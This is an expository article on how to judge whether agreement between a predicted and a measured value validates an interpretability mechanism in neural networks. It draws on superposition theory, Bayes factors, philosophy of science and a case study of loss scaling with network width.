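# Standards for Validating Interpretability Mechanisms When a Theoretical Prediction Matches a Measured Value

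## Predictions, measurements and mechanisms in the study of neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A network learns its procedures in training, so researchers have to work them out afterwards from the numbers inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. A mechanism here means the parts of a network, and the operations they perform, that together produce a stated behaviour. One way to test a proposed mechanism is to derive a number from it and compare that number with the value measured in a real network.

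In an invented example, a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) stores each of the 51,200 words and word fragments in its vocabulary as a list of 512 numbers. Each list defines an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. At most 512 arrows can be at right angles to one another in that space, so some must overlap. A researcher proposes that training packs the arrows efficiently and that the remaining overlap causes some of the model's mistakes. Her theory predicts a mean squared overlap of 1/m between two arrows, where m is the number of dimensions, which gives 0.00195 for m = 512. She measures 0.0020 and concludes that the model packs its vocabulary efficiently and that the remaining overlap limits its performance.

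The two numbers are close. Whether her conclusion follows is harder to settle, and even to discuss it takes some vocabulary.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes, layer by layer, for each input. The *width*, m, is the number of dimensions of the network's internal representation. The *loss* measures how wrong the outputs are on average, and training changes the weights to lower it. A *metric* is any quantity that can be computed from weights, activations or outputs, such as the loss or the mean squared overlap in the example.

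A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". Researchers do not use the word consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. The most useful of these for present purposes is the direction. In the model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt for their survey of the field, the activations at a layer form a vector h that is a weighted sum of feature directions:

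h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F w_F

Here F is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the current input. The sum is a hypothesis about networks. Sharkey and colleagues point to models in which some concepts do not fit it, though many others seem to.

### Why directions overlap

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If three directions are spread evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart, each pair has an overlap of −1/2, and the square of that is 1/4. At any width m, if the number of directions F is greater than m, some of them must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*.

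The least possible crowding has an exact value. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of F directions of length 1, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives a bound on the mean:

mean squared overlap ≥ (F − m) / (m(F − 1))

For three directions in a plane, the right-hand side is 1/4, as above. When F is much larger than m, it is close to 1/m, which is where the prediction in the invented example comes from. For 51,200 directions in 512 dimensions, it is 0.00193.

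When feature directions overlap, a readout along one also picks up activity along the others, which is called *interference*. Training can still favour superposition, because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, a positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h indicates the second. The readout fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens in 0.25 per cent of inputs. A network that kept the first feature and dropped the second would be wrong in 5 per cent of inputs.

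Small trained networks do learn such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which most later work in this area builds on, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were least sparse, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. With sparser features, it represented four as two opposed pairs, and with still sparser ones, it arranged all five in a pentagon. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent or important features tend to get directions with less interference, while crowding rare or unimportant ones together increases the loss less.

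### Probes, dictionaries, circuits and interventions

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict a property they chose in advance. If the prediction succeeds, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, though the network may not use it. A failed prediction doesn't show that the information is absent. When two features share one dimension, for example, the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each, however rare the features are, while a simple nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly.

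A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to reconstruct another network's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that the directions in the dictionary correspond to the features of the network under study.

A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, responsible for a particular behaviour. Its *faithfulness* measures how well it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when researchers remove or replace everything else.

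*Ablation* means overwriting some activations with zeros, or with their average, to see what stops working. *Activation patching* instead replaces them with activations from a run of the same network on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If activations copied from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run move the answer from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test does not single out the parts of the network that handle English or facts about places in general. Ablation and patching are both *interventions*, deliberate changes that researchers make to a network, its training or its activations to see what else changes.

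### The form of a validation claim

The researcher in the invented example made a *validation claim*, which is a claim that a mechanism has support because the value it predicts for a metric agrees with the measured value.

1. The mechanism, together with some auxiliary assumptions, implies that a metric has the value v.
2. A measurement gives the value v′, with some error.
3. The values v and v′ agree, so the mechanism is at work.

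An *auxiliary assumption* is one that is needed to derive the number but is not part of the mechanism. The packing theory describes how training arranges features. To derive 0.00195 from it, the researcher also had to assume that each vocabulary item is exactly one feature, that the stored list of numbers gives its direction, and that she may rescale all the arrows to length 1 before comparing them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of machine learning for scientific discovery, proposes that authors list their assumptions about the mechanism separately from those about the measurement. Efficient packing would go on the first list and the other three assumptions on the second. Some theories contain a *free parameter*, a quantity that researchers set by fitting it to data instead of deriving it. The packing prediction has none, which counts in its favour.

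*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) makes a claim of the same form. It proposes that larger language models have a lower loss because of superposition, with interference between features as the source of the loss. Under this mechanism, the part of the loss that depends on model size should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, so the predicted exponent is 1. Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of openly available language models, treating each token (a word or word fragment) as one feature. They fitted the models' losses and obtained an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The mean squared overlaps in those models also roughly followed 1/m. They concluded that superposition is "an important mechanism underlying the observed neural scaling laws".

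The last step of the argument, from "v and v′ agree" to "the mechanism is at work", needs care. For Sharkey and colleagues, validating a hypothesis means asking whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour, and a matching number is a good prediction of something. But they also complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and it is easy to make that mistake at this step.

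### What a reader might conclude from a match

A reader might draw three conclusions from the measured 0.0020, each needing more evidence than the one before. The first is that the formula 1/m describes this metric. The second is that the network is in the regime the theory assumes, with its features efficiently packed. The third is that packing causes the behaviour, here the model's mistakes.

Even the formula has little support so far. The one measurement, taken at a single width, fits 1/m, but it fits a constant overlap of about 0.002 equally well. Measuring narrower and wider models would distinguish the two, since 1/m gives 0.0039 at width 256 and 0.00098 at width 1,024. If the formula held at all three widths, it would describe the metric well, but it still wouldn't distinguish trained networks from random directions, which also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

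Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. The mean overlap does not test the second condition, so it cannot establish that a network is in the superposition regime. Suppose that training sorted the 51,200 vocabulary items into 512 groups of 100, gave every item in a group the same direction, and set the groups at right angles to one another. The overlap would be 0 for nearly all pairs and 1 for the rest. The mean squared overlap would be 0.00193, exactly the value for the most efficient packing, even though the network could not tell the items within a group apart. To exclude this case, a researcher would have to examine the whole distribution of overlaps and check that the items can be recovered.

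To establish the causal conclusion, the researcher would need to change the overlap while holding the width and everything else as steady as she can, and see whether the loss moves by the predicted amount. Better measurements of the same kind would not be enough. Even a clear effect can leave other questions unanswered. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several questions that a single experiment tends to conflate: whether the network uses the information it represents, whether a given component matters to the behaviour, what role the component plays, and how the roles fit together. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the immediate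 effect was misleading evidence of what the region itself does. Ablating a component of a neural network can mislead in a similar way, because other components sometimes take over part of its function.

How far the match should raise anyone's belief in any of these conclusions depends on how likely it would have been without the mechanism.

### Six levels of claim about a feature

Shi and colleagues have published a finer scale with six levels, L1 to L6, that grades claims about a feature by the kind of evidence they require. The table applies it to the feature "the text is in French".

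| Level | What the claim asserts | What would support it for "the text is in French" |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations | A probe beats a constant guess |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | A linear probe meets an error limit fixed beforehand |
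| L3, identification | The analysis recovers the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | The direction found is the one in which the network encodes French |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour | The model continues French texts as before |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the direction harms predictions on French text, by way of the named components |
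| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it | The account gives the right answer for an edit that nobody has yet tried |

The levels are ordered by increasing detail of explanation, but Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that each level implies those below it. A decoder may recover feature values accurately even though the data do not determine the underlying directions, which satisfies L2 but not L3. A replacement may preserve the network's behaviour but compute it differently, which satisfies L4 but not L6. The choice of method does not settle the level either. A successful probe supports L1 or L2. Sparse autoencoders are meant to establish L3, but they do so only under further assumptions about the features, and a claim at L5 requires an intervention.

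Shi and colleagues report a 2023 study in which Gurnee and others found single neurons that detect French text and ablated one in each of two language models. The loss rose by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. Finding a neuron that detects French therefore does little to show how much a model depends on it, particularly in the larger model.

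The measured overlap of 0.0020 does not by itself reach any of the six levels, because it is an average over all pairs of directions and does not describe any one feature. The researcher's auxiliary assumption that each stored list is the direction of one feature presupposes L3. To show that her network is in the theory's regime, she would need L2 evidence for far more than 512 vocabulary items at once. Her causal conclusion would need evidence at L5, and also at L6 if she claims that efficient packing explains the mistakes as well as contributing to them.

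## When agreement between a predicted and a measured number is evidence

Psychologists and philosophers of science argued about matches between theory and measurement long before anyone looked for features in a language model. Most of their conclusions apply unchanged to neural networks, because they concern the inference from "the predicted and measured values agree" to "the mechanism is at work", whatever the mechanism is.

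### What a good fit leaves out

*How persuasive is a good fit* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) argues that the common practice of treating a close fit to the data as support for a theory with free parameters is a mistake. The fit alone does not show which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, or how likely other outcomes were beforehand. The theory might have been able to fit any plausible result.

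Suppose a theory predicts that a network's loss falls as a power of its width but doesn't specify the exponent. An exponent of 0.3 would fit the theory as well as an exponent of 1, so a close fit supports little beyond the power law itself. If the theory instead predicts an exponent of 1, a measurement of 1.0 ± 0.5 is still weak evidence for it, because that measurement hardly excludes 0.3. Even a precise match would be weak evidence if nearly every way of building and training a network gave an exponent close to 1, since the match would then be likely even if the theory were false.

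Roberts and Pashler wanted researchers to first work out how a theory constrains the possible outcomes, then assess how firmly the actual outcomes agree with those constraints, and check that plausible alternative outcomes would have contradicted the theory. They also said they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

In 2002, Rodgers and Rowe replied with six supposed counterexamples to Roberts and Pashler's historical claim. Three came from outside psychology, including Kepler's theory. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler found the three psychological cases flawed. They accepted the other three as good practice but denied that they were counterexamples, arguing that anyone could see how Kepler's theory constrained the observations, and so how the observations might have contradicted it. This answer makes their historical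 claim hard to refute, because a successful theory no longer counts against it if the theory's fit could plausibly have failed. The exchange doesn't affect their practical advice, which Kepler's theory illustrates well.

One way to follow the advice is to publish the models that failed. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* (2026), a paper on how people search a display for a target, presents a sequence of models that adds mechanisms, parameter adjustments and strategies one after another. The early models fit badly, so a reader can see what each addition contributes and which data the theory could not have fitted without it.

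### A worked Bayes factor

A *Bayes factor* takes into account the third missing fact, how likely other outcomes were. It is the probability of the measured value under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The odds between the two hypotheses after the measurement equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor.

Take a theory that predicts an exponent of 1.00 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a measurement of 0.98 with an error of 0.04. If both uncertainties follow bell curves and are independent, they combine as

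√(0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.064

Under the theory, measured values should therefore follow a bell curve centred on 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.064. Because the exponent is continuous, the calculation uses the height of this curve (the probability density) at the measured value. The height is 6.23 at the centre and 6.23 × exp(−0.02² / (2 × 0.064²)) = 6.23 × 0.952 = 5.93 at 0.98.

A rival hypothesis under which all exponents from 0 to 2 are equally likely has a probability density of 1/2 across that range. The Bayes factor is therefore 5.93 / 0.5, or about 12 to 1 in favour of the theory. If the two were equally likely before the measurement, the theory now has a probability of 92 per cent. If the rival was ten times as likely, the theory's probability is now only 54 per cent.

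A second rival also predicts 1.00 with an uncertainty of 0.05, so both densities are 5.93. The ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. Repeating the measurement won't change them either, however precise it is. For the packing theory, random directions are a similar rival explanation.

The Bayes factor of 12 also depends on how wide a range of values the first rival allows. If the range were 0 to 10, the same match would give a factor of 59 in favour of the theory, and if it were 0.8 to 1.2, the factor would be 2.4. A researcher can make a match look impressive by comparing the theory with a rival that nobody believes, so a Bayes factor means little unless the researcher names the rival and justifies its range.

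### Risky predictions and severe tests

The psychologist Paul Meehl made a related complaint about psychology in 1967. Physical theories typically predict numerical values, so better instruments and more data make it harder for a false theory to survive. Psychological theories typically predict only a direction, such as one group scoring higher than another. Because almost any two groups differ a little, Meehl argued, the chance of finding a significant difference in the predicted direction approaches one half with enough data, even for a worthless theory. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and...* (2026) that he had missed this contrast on earlier readings, although it is in the paper's opening paragraph.

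Suppose the theory in the exponent example predicts exactly 1, with no uncertainty. A measurement of 0.98 ± 0.04 then favours it over the 0-to-2 rival by about 18 to 1. If a better experiment gives 0.98 ± 0.005, the prediction is four standard errors from the measurement, and the evidence favours the rival by about 19 to 1. The better experiment has less effect on the theory with an uncertainty of 0.05. It raises that theory's advantage from 12 to about 15, and greater precision could not raise it much further. A theory that predicts only that wider networks have a lower loss could gain at most a factor of 2 over a rival that gives each direction an even chance, and no serious rival does that, because everyone expects wider networks to do better.

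Gelman thinks theories of human behaviour like those in physics are gross oversimplifications, and he would rather build the best available model and expect to replace it. Meehl's advice is more promising for neural networks, because a researcher can read every weight and train the same design many times.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo considers a test of a hypothesis severe to the extent that the hypothesis is unlikely to pass if it is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes her account. Suppose the exponent theory passes when the measured value is within 0.13 (two combined standard deviations) of 1.00. If the theory is false and the true exponent is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the theory passes about 13 per cent of the time, so the test is fairly severe. But the theory passes about 95 per cent of the time if the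 true explanation is the other mechanism that also predicts 1.00 ± 0.05, so the test can barely distinguish the two. A statement that a prediction was severely tested is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which errors the test would have detected.

### What a fitted constant costs

Suppose the theory implied an exponent of c instead of 1, where c is a constant that nobody has derived and that could reasonably lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The researcher fits c to the measurement, obtains 0.98, and reports perfect agreement.

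Before the measurement, this theory spread its probability evenly over a range of length 1, so its probability density at 0.98 was 1.0. If c could instead have been anything from 0 to 2, the density would have been 0.5, and the theory would have been no more specific than its rival.

| Theory of the exponent | Density at 0.98 | Ratio to the 0-to-2 rival |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 1.00 ± 0.05 | 5.9 | 12 |
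| Constant c between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Constant c between 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Constant c set to 0.98 after the measurement, treated as a prediction | 6.2 | 12.5 |

The last row shows the mistake to avoid. The fitted theory appears to do slightly better than the one that predicted the number in advance, because its curve matches the data exactly.

A constant fitted to one set of data can still provide evidence for a theory when it is used to predict another. Suppose the researcher fits c to one family of models and then measures a second family, for which the theory requires the same constant. The theory now predicts 0.98, with a total uncertainty of 0.091 that combines the uncertainty in c, the theory's own uncertainty of 0.05 for the new family, and the new measurement error of 0.04. If the measured value is 1.00, the Bayes factor is 8.6 in favor of the theory over a rival that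 again allowed any value from 0 to 2.

John Worrall, a philosopher of science, makes the same distinction with an example from optics. Light from a sodium lamp produces bright and dark fringes when it passes through two slits, and a physicist can calculate the light's wavelength from their spacing. The fringes then support the wave theory with that wavelength only if there is independent evidence for the wave theory. If the theory, using the calculated wavelength, also correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that pattern supports the wave theory itself.

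Researchers who use some of their data to fix the constants must choose which data to use. Meehl and Niels Waller proposed in 2002 that researchers estimate the parameters of a path model (a diagram of which variables influence which) from some of the measured correlations and then put the model and its alternatives to risky tests. MacCallum, Browne and Preacher, in *Comments on the Meehl–Waller (2002) Procedure for Appraisal of Path Analysis Models*, shared much of that outlook but objected that the procedure used only one subset of correlations for the estimates, although several would usually have worked. For exponents, the equivalent precaution would be to fix c with each family of models in turn and report every result.

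### Predicting a value and accommodating one

The argument so far has not depended on when the prediction was made, but many people feel that a theorist who named 1.00 before the measurement deserves more credit than one who named it afterwards. Philosophers call the first case prediction and the second accommodation, although most now distinguish them by whether the theorist used the data to build the theory, regardless of when the data arrived. By this definition, Einstein predicted the drift in Mercury's orbit even though it was already known, because he did not use it to construct general relativity.

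John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some other ground behind it, and that this ground provides the extra support. Colin Howson added a case of accommodation, where someone builds a hypothesis from data already in hand. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. After many draws, an observer proposes that the true proportion is close to the observed one, and the data support her hypothesis very well. In a similar example from Mayo, a teacher calculates the average test score of a class from the full list of scores. The resulting hypothesis could hardly fit the list if it were false.

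Both examples rely on undisputed facts about how random draws behave and what an average is. A proposed mechanism in a neural network rarely has such facts behind it, and the mechanism itself is in doubt.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger of accommodation is overfitting, which means fitting the random error in the data along with the pattern. In their example, two scientists, Penny and Annie, end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers after seeing all of it. If both theories are known and can be compared directly on how well they balance fit against simplicity, the fact that Penny predicted some of the data is no further evidence for her theory. Hitchcock and Sober measure that balance with the Akaike criterion, which is the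 logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model, minus the number of adjustable parameters. If an outsider does not know what the theories are or how they were built, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer whose aim may or may not be reliable. When a theory fits a result, the fit is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to find the truth, but only if she did not design the theory to fit that result. White thinks an undesigned fit keeps this advantage even for a reader who knows everything the scientific community knows, because nobody can fully see how reliable the community's methods of judging evidence are.

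Accommodating existing data can also have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who already has a hypothesis has a motive to manipulate or fabricate data to fit it, whereas data collected before the hypothesis are less open to that suspicion. Even without fraud, a researcher who knows that an exponent should be 1 may bias the measurement by trying several ranges of model size and stopping at the one that gives 0.98.

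Hitchcock and Sober seem to have the stronger argument for most practical purposes. A reader who could see the derivation, every constant in it and every choice behind the measurement could work out the Bayes factor without knowing whether the prediction came first. Readers of a published paper seldom see all that, so they rely on the order of events instead, and people can fake that order. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who announces as a prediction something she has already observed. She seems to be claiming more support than she has, which makes sense only if accommodation gives less support than prediction. Registering a prediction before the measurement lets readers check the order.

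### Numerical coincidence

In 1951 Friedrich Lenz published a two-sentence note that offered no theory. He observed that the best measured ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was 1836.12 ± 0.05 and that 6π⁵ is 1836.12.

Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016), in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, asked how surprising such a match is. They took 14 familiar constants (the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e and three others) and seven operations, such as adding, multiplying and raising to a power. Each formula used three constants and two operations, which allows 14³ × 7² = 134,456 combinations. They calculated how often a randomly chosen number matches at least one of these formulas in every digit. Numbers of one or two digits always did. About 86 per cent of three-digit numbers did, but only 1.2 per cent of numbers with five digits, such as 1836.1, so Lenz's match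 is mildly surprising. With a longer list of named constants, the figure for five digits rose to 42 per cent.

By 2015 physicists had measured the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's as 1836.15267245, with an error of 0.00000075. The first five digits still agree with Lenz's formula, 6π⁵, but the gap is about 46,000 times the error, so the formula cannot be an exact law. As Meehl expected, better measurement made the test harder to pass. Amir and colleagues contrast Lenz's formula with a constant in the law for the heat that a black body radiates, 40.8026…, which matches 2π⁵/15 to seven figures because Planck's theory of radiation implies that value.

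Researchers usually know the exponents of neural networks to only about two digits, and at that precision a prediction can easily match a measurement by coincidence. There are 25 fractions from 0 to 2 inclusive with a denominator of 6 or less, and about 78 per cent of all values in that range lie within 0.04 of one of them. Only 4 per cent lie within 0.04 of the number 1. A researcher who derived 1 beforehand and then measured 0.98 ± 0.04 has therefore passed a test that most values would have failed. If the researcher had measured first and then looked for an argument that gives a simple fraction, there would usually have been one close enough to match.

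Searching through many measurements, like searching through many formulas, makes a chance match more likely. Mayo cites a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance. Authors who report one matching metric should also report how many metrics they computed and how many derivations they tried.

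### Auxiliary assumptions and where the blame falls

A failed prediction shows only that the mechanism or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated with Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune.

Something similar could happen with the packing theory. Suppose the researcher had measured a mean squared overlap of 0.0030 instead of 0.0020. One explanation is that training might not pack the arrows efficiently. Another is that all 51,200 arrows might share a common component of length 0.185, which would bring the overlap to about 0.0030 even if the rest of each arrow were perfectly packed. That shared component cannot help distinguish vocabulary items. In that case, the false assumption would be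 that the stored list, as it stands, gives the direction of the feature.

How much a mismatch should lower confidence in the mechanism or in the auxiliary assumptions depends on how credible each was beforehand. Suppose a researcher gives the mechanism an 80 per cent probability and each of three independent auxiliary assumptions 75 per cent, so the probability that all three hold is 42 per cent. Suppose also that a mismatch is impossible if the mechanism and all three assumptions are true, and equally likely under every other combination. After a mismatch, the probability of the mechanism falls only to 70 per cent, while the probability that all three assumptions hold falls to 13 per cent. If the assumptions had been well tested, the mismatch would have lowered the probability of the mechanism far more.

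Researchers attached to a mechanism can blame a failed prediction on something else, such as a faulty measurement, so that explanation needs evidence of its own. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend their light by 1.75 arcseconds. Two results agreed with the prediction and a third did not. They discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision, arguing that the claim about the mirror had itself passed a severe test, but another philosopher, Robert Hudson, disputes how good the evidence was. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (2026) makes the general point that a poor fit shows there is a discrepancy, and researchers then have to find where it lies.

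False assumptions can also produce a match. Suppose a theory holds that loss is proportional to the mean squared overlap between features, and assumes that this overlap falls as 1/m. The theory then predicts that loss falls as 1/m. If loss is actually proportional to the square of the mean squared overlap, and the mean squared overlap falls only as 1/√m, the measured loss will still fall as 1/m. The mechanism and the assumption are both wrong, but their errors cancel. Measuring the overlap separately at several widths would reveal the errors, which is a reason to test the intermediate steps of a derivation as well as its final result. There are real cases of false premises leading to successful predictions in astronomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of scientific realism include among these premises some of the assumptions Adams and Leverrier used to predict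 Neptune's position.

Auxiliary assumptions can determine which of two theories fits the data better. Psychologists disagree about whether visual memory holds a few items and loses the rest completely, or keeps some information about everything, however degraded. A widely cited 2008 study favoured the first view. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* (2024), Robinson, Williams and colleagues reanalysed data from that study and a later replication. The two theories had been tested under different assumptions about, for example, how people's bias in answering changes as they have more to remember. Under matching assumptions, the theories fitted equally well, except in one of the replication's experiments, where the second fitted better. Part of the problem was that some experiments had measured only three points, too few to distinguish the straight line predicted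 by the first theory from the curve predicted by the second.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, measure how strongly a theory is tied to its test by the number and credibility of the auxiliary assumptions. Their scale runs from theories that imply an effect must appear under stated conditions to theories that imply only that effects of some general kind exist somewhere, which researchers then look for. Their numerical example starts with even odds on the theory in both cases and makes a true effect five times as likely if the theory is true than if it is false. The studies detect 80 per cent of real effects and report an effect in 5 per cent of the cases where none exists.

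| | Theory that only guides a search | Theory that implies the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the effect is real if the theory is true | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Chance that it is real if the theory is false | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the theory after a positive study | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the theory after a negative study | 0.48 | 0.20 |

A positive result from the search is weaker evidence because few of the effects tested are real. Of every 100 effects that researchers test, about six are real. They detect five of those and also get about five false positives, so about half the positive findings are wrong. A negative result barely counts against the theory, because the theory did not require that particular effect.

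The claim that superposition affects the performance of language models leaves a lot of room to search for a supporting result. It allows for many metrics, layers and models, and a researcher who finds no effect in one place can reasonably try another. The claim that the width-dependent part of the loss falls as 1/m leaves much less room, provided that researchers state beforehand which models it covers, how they will separate that part of the loss from the rest, and what they will count as a feature.

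## Deriving and measuring an exponent: language model loss and network width

Liu and colleagues predicted that language model loss falls as a power of network width, with an exponent of 1, and measured 0.91 ± 0.04. The case is worth following in full because they published the derivation, the code and most details of the fit. Both the prediction and the best evidence for it come from a network much smaller than a language model.

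### A toy model with adjustable superposition

The network is a variant of the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input is a list of F numbers, one per feature. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, and its strength when present is a random number between 0 and 2. By default, one feature is present on average. A matrix W compresses the input into m numbers, and the same matrix expands them into F outputs. The network then adds an adjustable constant to each output and sets any negative result to zero. The loss is the squared difference between output and input, summed over the features. Row i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The network represents the feature if the length of Wᵢ is close to 1 and has dropped it if the length is close to 0.

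Whether such a network uses superposition normally depends on the data. To vary the two separately, Liu and colleagues used weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With enough weight decay, the network keeps about m features, nearly at right angles to one another, and drops the rest, which they call weak superposition. They also reversed the technique, so that each step pushed every row towards length 1. The network then kept all its features, which had to overlap. This is strong superposition. Two networks with the same width and the same data could therefore end up in different regimes, for which the theory gives different exponents.

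### Two derivations and one observed rule

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features. A dropped feature of strength v adds v² to the loss, which is 4/3 on average for strengths between 0 and 2. If the network represents the k most frequent features perfectly, then

loss = (4/3) × (pₖ₊₁ + pₖ₊₂ + … + p_F)

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i^α and α greater than 1. If k is about m and F is much larger, the sum falls as 1/m^(α − 1). Doubling the width then lowers the loss by 13 per cent when α = 1.2 (an exponent of 0.2) and by half when α = 2 (an exponent of 1).

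Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When feature j alone is present, output i should be 0 but receives a contribution proportional to the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap. The lower bound on the mean squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m if training gets close to that bound. This argument doesn't depend on the features' frequencies, which is why Liu and colleagues call the scaling robust.

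At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have equal overlaps at the bound. In the trained networks, roughly m²/2 features had rows longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was close to the bound. The remaining features had larger overlaps. In the worst case, their contribution to the loss is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as 1/m^(2(α − 1)).

That leaves two candidate exponents, 1 and 2(α − 1). The trained networks followed the larger:

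exponent ≈ max(1, 2(α − 1))

The switch occurs at α = 1.5. Liu and colleagues present this rule as an observation and say they cannot predict exactly where the switch occurs. The rule doesn't follow from adding the two contributions, because in a sum of two power laws the one that falls more slowly dominates at large widths, which would give the smaller exponent. They suggest that when frequencies are very uneven, training protects the most frequent features, so most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones.

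The rule was less accurate in a further set of networks with 1,000 features and widths from 50 to 150, where m²/2 was always larger than the number of features. The exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5, but above that it rose less than the rule predicts. The exponent of 1 has an approximate derivation, while the rule for steeper frequencies is a summary of how the networks behaved.

### Carrying the prediction over to language models

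For language models, Liu and colleagues took W to be the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token, so F is the vocabulary size. The derivation needs several auxiliary assumptions that the toy model did not.

| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Each token is one feature | None; it is a simplification |
| The model represents every token | No row of the head has length zero |
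| Token frequencies have α below 1.5 | Fitted values of α are close to 1 for four vocabularies on four datasets |
| The loss follows the squared overlap | An expansion for small overlaps, in an idealised case |
| Depth does not spoil the exponent | An argument that depth and width should contribute similar amounts of loss |

The fourth assumption is needed because language models minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, not squared error. Liu and colleagues considered a final activation that points exactly along the correct token's row. If the overlaps are small and the average row length does not change with width, the part of the loss that depends on width is then proportional to the squared overlaps. They checked the row lengths, which hardly varied with model size. The idealised activation remains an assumption, since it leaves out every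 error the earlier layers make.

The four model families were OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues evaluated each model once on each of four collections of text. Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss does not approach zero in very wide models, so they fitted

L = C/m^a + constant

with one C and one exponent a for all the models, and a separate constant for every combination of family and dataset. That makes 16 constants and 18 free parameters in all.

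Including the constants is legitimate because the theory doesn't predict how unpredictable a text is, but they make the exponent harder to measure. Suppose the true exponent is 0.7 and the widths are 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. A curve with exponent 1 and its own values of C and the constant can fit those four losses with errors of at most 3.2 per cent of the width-dependent loss at width 512. Sharing C and a between families helps to distinguish the curves if the families do have the same values. Liu and colleagues chose the shared form because the plotted losses looked like straight lines in 1/m with similar slopes.

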